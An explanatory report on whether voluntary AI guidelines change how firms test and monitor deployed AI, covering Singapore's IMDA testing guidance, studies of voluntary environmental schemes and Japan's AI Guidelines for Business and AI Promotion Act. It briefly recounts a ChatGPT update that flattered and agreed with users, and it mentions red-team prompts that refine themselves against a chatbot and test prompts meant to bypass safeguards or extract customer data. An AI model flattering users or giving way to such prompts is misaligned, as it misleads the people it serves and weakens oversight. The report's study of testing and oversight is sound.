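# Does non-binding AI governance change how firms test and monitor the AI they deploy?

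## What is non-binding agile governance, and what would count as a change in firms' behaviour?

Soft law means guidelines, codes and commitments that state what firms should do but carry no legal penalty of their own. Much of the world's AI governance takes this form. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI that appeared between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30% had a publicly stated mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee or an internal procedure. The count predates ChatGPT and the guidance that followed it, so these proportions may have changed.

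Non-binding governance, or soft law, includes private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes, according to Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It also includes voluntary commitments, which are public promises by named companies, often to a government, to take stated measures. Leading AI developers have made such promises to the White House about testing. Governments also accept soft law themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in its *Public consultation on the draft Recommendation for Agile Regulatory Governance* that its Recommendations are not legally binding but represent a political commitment, and that countries which adhere to them should do their best to carry them out. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from BIICL, a London institute for comparative law, says compliance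 with soft law usually rests on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance.

A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce by order, fine or other sanction. Some statutes set out duties without attaching a sanction. *ＡＩ時代に対応する規制・制度改革の在り方* (2026), a set of briefing materials from Japan's Cabinet Office on regulatory reform for the age of AI, reproduces a government panel's view that writing a duty into law disciplines firms to some extent even without a penalty. That may be so, but a duty that nobody can enforce is still soft law on the definition above, even if it appears in a statute.

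### Agile does not mean non-binding

Agile governance means governing by goals and guidelines that rule-makers revise repeatedly as technology and evidence change, while firms choose how to meet them. A study group at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2022) developed this idea, arguing that detailed rules for fast-moving technology soon become obsolete and that firms know far more about their own systems than regulators do. The group proposed two loops. In the inner loop, an organisation designs and implements its controls, evaluates whether they meet its goals, and improves them if they fall short. In the outer loop, it keeps re-examining the conditions and risks around it, including changes in the law, and revises the goals themselves.

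The rules in those loops need not be voluntary, and agile governance can include severe penalties. In one of the study group's designs, regulation sets the goals and firms choose the methods, with detailed rules for cases as dangerous as nuclear power plants. The group also proposed strict criminal liability for accidents. Prosecutors would hold off if a firm could not have foreseen the accident, cooperated with investigators and promised improvements. A firm that refused would face heavy fines and could lose its certification.

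Japan's Telecommunications Business Act is an older example. It requires carriers to keep their equipment up to technical standards. Japan's Cabinet Office points out that the Act lists only what the standards must secure, such as the secrecy of communications and protection against serious disruption of service. The responsible ministry writes the standards in an ordinance, which it can update without going back to parliament. Carriers remain legally bound to meet the current version.

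A guideline can become outdated. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for AI governance in 2020. Chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce language, spread from late 2022. IMDA published its framework for generative AI in 2024, according to its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). A firm that bought such a chatbot in 2023 and followed the 2020 framework was using guidance older than the product.

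Agile governance is often also non-binding, for a practical reason. The Japanese panel observed that a rule with penalties must define its scope clearly because it affects people's rights, which takes time. Ministries can amend a guideline much faster, but they have to rely on firms' own initiative. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are both agile and non-binding. MIC and METI call them a "Living Document" in *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business" Ver1.2* (2026), and had revised them three times by March 2026. However, fast revision does not show whether any firm has done anything differently. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) accordingly supports non-binding approaches only if governments can properly monitor the outcomes.

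### Testing and monitoring a chatbot

Japan's guidelines distinguish three roles. The developer builds the AI model or system, the provider offers it as a product or service, and the user uses it in its own business. If an electronics retailer has a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and refunds, the developer is the company that trained the language model, the provider is the software firm that turned the model into a customer-service product, and the user is the retailer. If the retailer builds the chatbot itself on a licensed model, it is also the provider.

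Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI system for failures, misuse or bias before release or use. IMDA divides this into choosing the relevant risks and a pass mark, running the tests, and analysing the results. Its guide covers five risks: false or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to make the system ignore its safeguards. The retailer would probably worry most about false answers, because a chatbot that promises refunds the company does not offer will lose it money or customers.

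To test for this, staff write a set of questions and pair each with the correct answer from company policy. One of IMDA's examples asks about the refund policy for a television. The tester feeds the questions to the chatbot and compares its answers with the correct ones. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

- Precision = accurate claims in the chatbot's answer ÷ all claims in the chatbot's answer
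- Completeness = accurate claims in the chatbot's answer ÷ all claims in the correct answer

If the chatbot makes five claims about refunds and four are accurate, its precision is 80%. If the correct answer contains eight claims, its completeness is 50%, because the customer heard only four of the eight things they needed to know.

The test set should also include questions the chatbot should decline. IMDA's example is whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes, which is outside the role of a shop's chatbot. Other testers try to extract another customer's details or get the chatbot to ignore its instructions. IMDA recommends repeating tests because the same question can produce different answers.

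How well an AI application must perform in testing depends on its use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) notes that a clinical application has a lower tolerance for error than a customer service chatbot. The report covers a Singapore-led project that paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. IMDA leaves the pass mark to each organisation but advises setting it before testing, so that it isn't adjusted to fit the results. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes question calls for investigation even when an application meets that threshold.

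Post-deployment monitoring consists of logging, review and incident handling. The retailer might keep transcripts, read a sample every week for wrong promises, give customers a way to report bad answers, and name someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off. The retailer also needs to test again. IMDA describes pre-deployment results as a snapshot, because the underlying model can drift and its users can change. It suggests checking periodically with a small part of the original test set, adding questions where user feedback exposes a gap, and repeating the original tests after a significant change such as a new language model.

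### Four levels of evidence

If a government publishes a guideline recommending all this, evidence that the retailer has responded can fall into four levels. Knowledge means that people in the firm know the guideline exists and roughly what is in it. Policy means that the firm has written a rule, for instance that no chatbot goes live without a test report. Practice means that staff actually run the refund questions and read the transcripts. Consequence means that the results change a release or a running system, for instance because the firm delays the launch by a month or takes the chatbot offline.

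Evidence at one level does not establish the next. A compliance officer may read the guideline and conclude that it concerns the software supplier, or a firm may write a policy and not apply it. A similar problem has been measured for Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which covers the running of companies in general, not AI. Under the Code's "comply or explain" format, a company either follows a principle or publicly says why it does not. METI cites 2018 survey material in which 28% of responding companies said they complied only formally, with some measures not yet implemented in substance. The true share may well have been higher, since companies had little reason to exaggerate this failing.

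The step from practice to consequence is the easiest to overlook, because a firm that tests its AI looks careful whether or not the results affect its decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT but missed the model's sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The company ran automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. Most results looked good, though some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update after weighing the experts' unease against the positive signals from the user trial.

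OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the tests did not stop it. Monitoring after release led the company to change a running system within days. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Tests that cannot stop a release may still be useful, but they are weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than tests that can.

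Two of IMDA's case studies show the same difference on a smaller scale. In one, a specialist firm attacked Changi Airport's customer service chatbot with prompts that the firm's software refined after each reply. The case study explains the method but gives no score and mentions no change to the chatbot, so it is evidence only of practice. The case study of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, is evidence of consequence because test results led the developers to add warnings on passages with weak support in the source.

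A test may change nothing because the system passed. But if a firm tests fifty releases and never delays or alters one, its testing is more likely to be a formality. The levels can also diverge in the other direction, since a small retailer may test its chatbot thoroughly without having a written policy or knowing that a guideline exists.

### Three kinds of record

What outsiders know about firms' conduct comes mostly from company disclosures, surveys and enforcement records. Each is biased in its own way.

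Firms can test and monitor their AI without disclosing it. An electronics retailer, for example, has no obvious reason to post its chatbot's test results, so the absence of published results is almost no evidence about whether it tests. Firms also choose what to disclose, and tend to describe policies more readily than failures. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but the company published it after the update had gone wrong. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not proactively announced the update.

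Surveys can reveal practices that firms don't publish, but careful firms are more likely to answer, and respondents are describing their own behaviour. Samples can also be very small. Japan's Cabinet Office reports a 2023 survey of firms that had used two regulatory schemes for new businesses. One, a "sandbox", lets approved firms run trials without the usual rules applying. Of its 25 users, 14 replied, and seven of those complained that the process was too slow. Because the other 11 did not reply, the share of all users with that complaint could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. For the other scheme, in which ministries tell a firm whether existing rules apply to its plans, only 34 of 121 firms replied, and the organisers had left out firms that received an answer they did not want. A survey about AI testing that went only to members of an AI safety association would also be skewed by whom it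 left out.

Enforcement records contain what an authority found, which depends on how hard it looked. If no retailer has been fined for an untested chatbot, every retailer may be testing, or the authority may have nobody working on chatbots. A jump in fines may reflect a larger budget. Soft law leaves no enforcement records because it has no penalties. Comparisons between soft law and binding rules therefore often set firms' self-reports against official findings, and some of the apparent difference may come from the type of evidence rather than from firms' behaviour.

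### What firms would have done anyway

Even perfect records would not show whether a guideline worked, because that depends on the counterfactual, which is what the firm would have done had the guideline, commitment or law not existed. The retailer has its own reasons to test a chatbot that can promise refunds, so it might have done so anyway.

Suppose 100 retailers sign a voluntary commitment to test their chatbots, and a year later 60 of them do, but 50 would have tested without signing. The commitment then raised testing by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

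The obvious remedy is to compare signatories with firms that did not sign. Say that only 20 of 100 non-signatories test their chatbots. The gap is now 40 points, which is still four times too large. It breaks down like this:

60 − 20 = (60 − 50) + (50 − 20)

The first bracket is the effect of the commitment, 10 points. The second, 30 points, is selection, the distortion that arises when the firms that join a scheme or answer a survey were already more careful than the rest. Following the same firms over time can also overstate the effect. If 35 of the signatories had tested the year before, a before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 25 points, although 15 of those would have come without the commitment, perhaps because testing tools got cheaper. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can instead understate the effect if non-signatories copy the signatories, because the gap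 between the groups shrinks.

Nobody can observe what firms would have done without the scheme, so researchers have to estimate the 50, for example from similar firms that the scheme did not reach or reached later. The AI Verify Foundation pilot had no such comparison. All 17 of its deployers took part in testing, because testing was the purpose of the project. Some may have done so only because the pilot found them a specialist, which would be a real effect, while others may have been about to hire one. The participation figure does not distinguish between the two. Binding rules need the same comparison, because a law that requires chatbot tests changes nothing at a retailer that was already running them.

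## Why would a firm follow a rule that nobody can enforce?

Testing a chatbot takes staff time and may delay its launch, so a retailer that tests one because of a guideline must expect some benefit. Research on older voluntary schemes, mostly environmental ones, suggests five possible motives. Each implies something different about which firms comply and when, so researchers can try to tell the motives apart.

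### Motives for complying

Some firms comply to head off a law. Video-game publishers created their rating system to keep the government out of their industry, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI site. If the threat of a law matters, firms should do more when legislators draft a bill and less when legislators abandon it. If nothing changes after they abandon it, the firms had some other reason to comply. A firm may also hope for gentler treatment from a regulator that already has power over it, which is part of how Japan's tradition of administrative guidance works.

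Concern for reputation can prompt firms to act quickly. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named large American polluters. The firms featured prominently in it immediately went to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and pledged to do better. Reputation can also be a problem for a whole industry. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. If reputation drives compliance, well-known firms should comply more than obscure ones and put most of their effort into what outsiders can see.

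Customers and business partners can make compliance a condition of doing business. *Soft law 2.0* cites insurers, funders and leading journals that require it. A retailer could likewise refuse to buy a chatbot without a test report, and liability and consumer law give it a reason to ask for one. If this is why firms comply, we should see suppliers start testing when a large buyer demands it, but no change among similar suppliers whose customers don't ask.

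A guideline can also help firms agree on a common method. A retailer can't easily compare two chatbots if one supplier measured invented answers and the other measured offensive language. Once most suppliers use the same test, each has a reason to use it, even without enforcement. If firms follow a guideline for this reason, they should drop their own tests in favour of the guideline's. Firms that cite the guideline but keep their old methods are probably complying for another reason.

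The last motive is that some firms want to do well but don't know how. If they only lack information, the least knowledgeable firms should change most, soon after they receive the guidance and without outside pressure. Two observations from environmental policy cast doubt on this. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with the chemical company Dow on a project that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. It then invited 65 other firms to try something similar, and none accepted, according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. Those firms may have doubted the savings or distrusted the group, but information about a profitable project was not enough to persuade them. A study of 16 chemical facilities also found that an industry code had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme.

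### Why firms might ignore it

The obvious reason is cost, especially if competitors save money by not testing. Firms can also free ride on an industry's good name. Suppose ten retailers of equal size use chatbots, and a scandal at one makes customers wary of them all. Testing costs each retailer $100,000 a year and, by preventing scandals, saves the ten of them $300,000 in total. A retailer gains from testing on its own only if

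market share × industry-wide benefit > cost of testing

With a 10% share, the retailer would get back only $30,000 of the $100,000 it spent on testing, so it doesn't test. Yet if all ten tested, each would receive $300,000 in benefits and come out $200,000 ahead. A retailer with 40% of the market would get back $120,000 and would test regardless of what the others did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) similarly argues that a company as large as DuPont had reason to support an industry code even if smaller firms took advantage.

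*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two further weaknesses of a code without penalties. One is adverse selection, where careless firms join to look like careful ones. The other is moral hazard, where firms adopt the code on paper but skip the work because nobody can tell.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Both weaknesses seem to have affected Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989. The industry's image was poor, particularly after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

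The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. These specified procedures but not results. For example, a company had to have a programme for continually reducing waste, but it could decide how much to reduce. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No third party had to check the report, and at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

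King and Lenox could check what members did because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then calculated:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and sector

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as expected if reputation motivates firms. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to join. Voluntary programs can therefore attract heavier polluters, unlike the retailer example in the previous section, where the more careful firms signed up.

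After the programme began, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. A before-and-after comparison also suggests that it did not help, since non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' by about 2.

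The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked. The non-members' better record has other possible explanations. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms outside it, in which case it did some good that the comparison misses. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, where members could have done better.

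The nuclear industry had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it set up to oversee safety at its own plants. The scheme involved few companies, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have an outside threat to discipline members, impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules. The chemical industry also moved in this direction, and by 2002 it had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

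### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme that invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Cuts were measured from 1988, so those a firm had made between 1988 and the programme's start also counted. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that by 1995 the EPA had invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 had joined. Participants filed a plan and received publicity and some technical help, but faced no penalty for missing their targets.

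The programme reached its final goal a year early by the EPA's count, but it is less clear whether participants did better than other firms. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) gives figures for several samples, and the gap between participants and other firms almost disappears in some of them.

| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals | Period | Joined | Did not join | Source |
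|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting firms | 1990–1996 | 59.3% | 42.9% | Innes and Sam |
| All firms in the EPA's participation data | 1991–1995 | 41.8% | 30.4% | Vidovic and Khanna |
| 368 publicly owned firms | 1991–1995 | 42.4% | 43.6% | Vidovic and Khanna |
| 2,034 facilities whose parent firms had joined | 1991–1995 | 46.3% | 42.8% | Vidovic and Khanna |

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers and corrected statistically for the possibility that participants would have cut their releases more than other firms anyway. They estimated that the programme reduced participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier study had put the effect below 19%. The larger estimate looks too high when compared with the first row of the table. If the programme accounted for 45 points of participants' 59% cut, they would have cut their releases by only about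 14% without it, while non-participants cut theirs by 43%. This is only a rough check, because the samples and measures differ.

Vidovic and Khanna found no effect when they compared facilities that had made their own commitment with others whose parent firms had also joined. This comparison could miss an effect if companies cut pollution at all their plants after joining. However, they also found no effect in a larger sample of 8,583 facilities that included plants whose parents had not joined. They count three earlier studies that found the programme effective and three that did not.

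A working paper from the EPA (2016) also describes the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed. It points out that every polluter faces the threat of regulation, so differences between participants and non-participants should shrink over time. If non-participants also cut their releases because they feared a law, comparing the two groups understates the threat's effect.

The evidence on why firms joined the program is more useful for AI. Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action against a firm raised its probability of joining by about 12 percentage points. Participants later faced less scrutiny from regulators, although the EPA had officially said that joining would not reduce it. Firms were also more likely to join in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that could lobby for tighter rules. Selling directly to consumers made no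 significant difference, perhaps because few consumers knew which firms had joined; even researchers had trouble getting the list. Vidovic and Khanna, however, found that regulatory pressure was generally a poor predictor of whether an individual facility joined.

### Keidanren's plan on carbon emissions

Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, began a voluntary plan on climate change in 1997. It eventually covered 34 industries in the industrial and energy sectors, which had produced 44.3% of Japan's carbon dioxide emissions in fiscal 1990. Their common target was to keep average emissions in fiscal 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level. According to the Japanese environmental research institute RITE (2014), government councils and a third-party committee reviewed progress every year. The plan therefore had more outside scrutiny than Responsible Care did at first. But industries faced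 no penalty if they missed their goals (Lu, Sugino and colleagues, 2021, *Success and Failure of the Voluntary Action Plan*).

Keidanren reports that emissions over those years averaged 12.1% below the 1990 level, and credits the plan. Firms may have beaten the target by 12 points because they tried hard or because the target was easy. Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group, objects that each industry chose its own measure, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of output or energy efficiency. The target period also included the global financial crisis, when factories produced less and so emitted less.

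The plan's effect is difficult to isolate, according to an assessment published by the International Energy Agency. Energy use per unit of output tends to fall faster in growing economies, whatever plans are in place. Comparing industries inside and outside the plan would help, but the two groups have different kinds of data. The plan clearly produced participation, targets and annual reviews, but the 12.1% figure alone does not show that the plan reduced emissions.

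### Does reading an ethics code change a developer's decisions?

These schemes combined information with publicity and some outside pressure. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) comes closer to testing information alone. The ACM is a professional association for computing. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half to read a short version of the ACM's code, described as the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

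Each participant then considered 11 dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less while the tests ran. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on this or any other dilemma, for students or professionals.

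None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This may mean that a real case with real consequences is more persuasive than a list of principles. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' answers on the Volkswagen dilemma runs from a 13-point fall in willingness to cheat to a 24-point rise. Participants also reported what they would do in a hypothetical company, with no manager following up. The comparison group had heard about ethical standards too, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other professions found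 fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

Hagendorff reviewed 22 major AI ethics guidelines and concluded that such guidelines mostly have no effect on decisions. The ACM experiment fits that view but is too small to establish it. It also concerned individuals, whereas a company can turn a guideline into a checklist that its developers must complete.

### How many AI programmes have any enforcement?

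If outside checks matter as much as King and Lenox suggest, most AI soft law looks weak. In the survey of 634 programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant summarised for Brookings, 30% had a stated mechanism. Even that figure overstates the use of outside checks, because *Soft law 2.0* explains that the mechanisms included staff training and a budget, as well as verification by third parties. 79% of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or principles, and only 16 programmes were certification or voluntary programmes.

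A stricter definition gives a much lower number. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decisions, had collected more than 160 guidelines by April 2020. Only ten of them (about 6%) contained concrete proposals for enforcement, according to CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*.

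Later counts measure legal force, so they do not form a trend with the earlier ones. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a review of 200 documents, 98% of which were soft law. Among documents from governments, 18.7% proposed legally binding regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual provisions in places, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. It found that 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body these governments had set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings.

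Governments are still issuing non-binding AI rules. In June 2026, a US executive order created a framework that lets companies submit their most capable models for government assessment up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the Federation of American Scientists calls it "a textbook example of soft law".

### Predictions for AI

The older record covers only a few schemes, and researchers disagree about some of the results. It still suggests conditions under which soft law is more likely to work, and these give predictions that evidence from AI firms could refute:

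- Firms will test and monitor more while a binding law looks likely, and will cut back if the threat recedes.
- Promises by a few large developers will hold up better than guidelines for thousands of firms, because each large developer suffers more from damage to the industry's name.
- Firms will do most where outsiders can see it. They will publish policies and reports more readily than they will let a bad test result delay a release.
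- Schemes in which an outsider checks the results will change practice more than schemes in which firms assess themselves.
- Guidance alone will spread knowledge, but it will change practice mainly at firms that already wanted to test and had the staff to do so.
- Signing a commitment will be a poor guide to a firm's conduct, since both careful firms and firms with something to hide have reasons to sign.

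The effect of pressure from business customers is harder to predict because these studies barely measured it. If it matters, software firms that sell chatbots to large companies will test their products more thoroughly than similar firms that sell to small shops, even when both have received the same guideline.

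## What does Japan ask of AI firms, and what powers stand behind it?

Japan's main guidance for AI firms is the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issue together. Firms can ignore these guidelines without breaking the law. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate and advise firms, but as passed it set no penalties. Any pressure to comply must therefore come from elsewhere, including other powers that ministries hold over the same firms.

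### Three guidelines merged into one

In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, the METI official 飯野 (2024) traces Japan's AI Guidelines for Business to three earlier documents: MIC's guidelines on developing AI (July 2017) and on using it (August 2019), and METI's on governing it (January 2022). The ministries merged them in April 2024. They chose soft law partly because detailed obligations might discourage innovation.

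*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, covers every organisation that develops, provides or uses AI in its business, including public bodies. The main text has 41 pages of principles, and a much longer appendix explains how to apply them. Version 1.0 appeared on 19 April 2024, version 1.01 that November and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The current version dates from 31 March 2026, and the ministries plan another update for March 2027.

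According to another law firm, Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries added AI agents, which act autonomously towards a goal, and physical AI, such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots, in version 1.2. They advise firms to build human judgement into these systems and to give them no more access than they need. They also clarified that a firm is both a developer and a provider if it trains an existing model further and offers it to others.

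Version 1.2 also gives firms more help sorting their uses of AI by risk. Among other aids, it recommends the list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which includes recruitment software. A Japanese firm following non-binding guidance may therefore classify its products using a list from a binding EU law.

### What firms should do before and after release

The guidelines contain ten principles for all firms, including safety, fairness and transparency, and specific measures for each role. These are the main measures on testing and monitoring:

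| | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release or use | Set performance requirements for expected and unexpected conditions; check for unfair bias | Check performance under customers' conditions, and whether these differ from what the developer expected | Check that the system works as specified; understand how accurate its output is |
| Records | Keep work records for later verification; document data and algorithms | Document the system's design and data processing | Keep the provider's documents |
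| Monitoring | Maintain quality as performance shifts in use; follow new methods of attack | Regularly check inputs, outputs and the model's reasons for signs of bias | Stay within the intended use; tell the provider if conditions change |
| When something fails | Explain the cause and the response | Share information on faults and incidents; deal with vulnerabilities | Answer questions from those affected, with the provider's help |

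All three should also log the system's inputs and outputs as far as reasonable, and decide in advance what to do if it becomes unsafe. The ministries refer developers of the most advanced systems to a code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The code calls for internal and independent external testing at several points, particularly before release.

The main text sets no pass mark for tests, no minimum period for keeping logs and no deadline for reporting an incident. Firms choose how long to keep logs, considering how useful they would be for finding the cause of an accident or proving who was liable. A firm that deletes its logs after a week and one that keeps them for five years could both say they follow the guidelines. A survey in which most firms say they follow the guidelines would therefore reveal little about what they do.

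### The governance cycle at a firm that sells a hiring tool

The guidelines arrange these measures in a cycle. Suppose a software firm trains a model and sells it as a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The firm is both developer and provider, and the employers that buy the tool are users. The ministries' example, published with version 1.0, is also a hiring tool, but one corporate group plays all three roles.

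The firm first lists what could go wrong, such as a model that has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women. It also finds out how applicants feel about AI screening and checks whether its staff have the skills to manage the risks.

The firm then decides whether to offer the tool and, if so, sets goals. For example, it might publish a policy that the tool will not disadvantage applicants because of their sex or nationality, and that a person will make every final decision. It can also simply adopt the guidelines' ten principles as its goals.

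The third step is to build a management system, which includes assigning roles, training staff and working out how to compare the tool with the goals. Most pre-deployment testing happens in this step. In the ministries' example, developers measure how accurately the model classifies applications and check whether trivial differences, such as punctuation, change its predictions. They also look for skews by nationality, race, sex and age in the training data and in the features that most influence the model. The provider's staff then try the tool on different companies, jobs and skill requirements, and check both its recommendations and the reasons it gives for them.

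The provider's staff also review the developers' results and approve the release. If they can withhold approval, a bad test result can delay the launch. Developers may be unable to fix some problems, such as when the training data include too few foreign or disabled applicants. The developers explain these problems to the provider and the recruiters, who agree on whether the recruiters can make up for them.

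Once the tool is in use, it logs every prediction. The provider's staff review the logs for strange results, unusually heavy use by one person and changes in bias. Recruiters make the final decision after seeing the reasons for the model's prediction and similar past cases, and they tell applicants that they use AI.

Next, the firm evaluates whether its management system works. It may find that nobody has read the logs for three months, or an outside expert may object to how the tool treats career breaks. In the ministries' example, recruiters can report poor predictions, developers can retrain the model, and recruiters have another way to screen applications if the model stops working.

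Finally, the firm repeats its risk analysis when conditions change and revises its goals if necessary. For example, if the firm tested a hiring tool on engineers' applications and an employer wants to use it to hire nurses, the firm should repeat the cycle.

The ministries' example is harder to apply for a firm that sells to other companies. A provider can see what recruiters in its own corporate group decided, but an outside supplier may never learn whom its customers hired. Unless its contract gives it that data, it can't tell whether its recommendations were any good. The ministries suggest using contracts to settle who is responsible for what, but a small supplier may struggle to impose terms on a large employer. The example is also hypothetical, so it is not evidence that any firm works this way.

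### Checklists, worksheets and the freedom to do nothing

The ministries' checklist for version 1.2 has nine questions for every firm, such as whether it has a policy on AI governance or privacy. The hiring firm could use them to find gaps when it builds its management system and again when it evaluates it. None of the questions directly covers testing before release, although one covers whether the firm has judged any remaining bias to be acceptable. A second list has twelve items from the Hiroshima principles, including assessing risks before release and dealing with incidents afterwards, but firms apply those items only where they consider them appropriate.

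The worksheet helps firms turn gaps into tasks by deciding who is responsible, writing down their approach and setting a review date. The two ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) tells firms to adapt the worksheet and use only the items they need.

Firms can also skip entire steps. Under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025), a firm that considers its risks minor does not have to assess its AI skills or set goals, but should tell stakeholders so and explain why. The hiring firm would find it hard to call its risks minor, because its tool affects people's livelihoods. But the firm makes that judgement itself, and the guidelines set no penalty for misjudging the risks or failing to explain. The ministries warn only that firms may lose business if society considers their efforts inadequate.

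The hiring firm must still protect applicants' data under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, whether or not it follows the guidelines.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. Article 7 requires businesses that provide or use AI to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. It also encourages them to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, but does not require them to test anything. There is no sanction for failing to cooperate, so the duty is soft law.

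Article 16 directs the government to study how people develop and use AI, including cases in which improper use has violated people's rights. The government can then give firms guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". If the hiring tool unfairly rejected women, officials could ask the firm for its test results and advise it to fix the model. If the firm refused, the Act as passed would not let officials fine it or order the tool off the market. Article 16 also does not require anyone to approve a system before release.

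The law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that the Act doesn't clearly define "other necessary measures". When the bill went to parliament, media reports suggested the government might publicly name firms. The guidelines it later issued under the Act don't mention naming, but a firm that values its reputation can't be sure officials will keep its case private.

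The Act also has a review clause, which requires the government to re-examine how the law is working as circumstances change and to take further measures if necessary. This gives firms some reason to expect stricter rules if they behave badly, though it is a weaker threat than a bill already before parliament.

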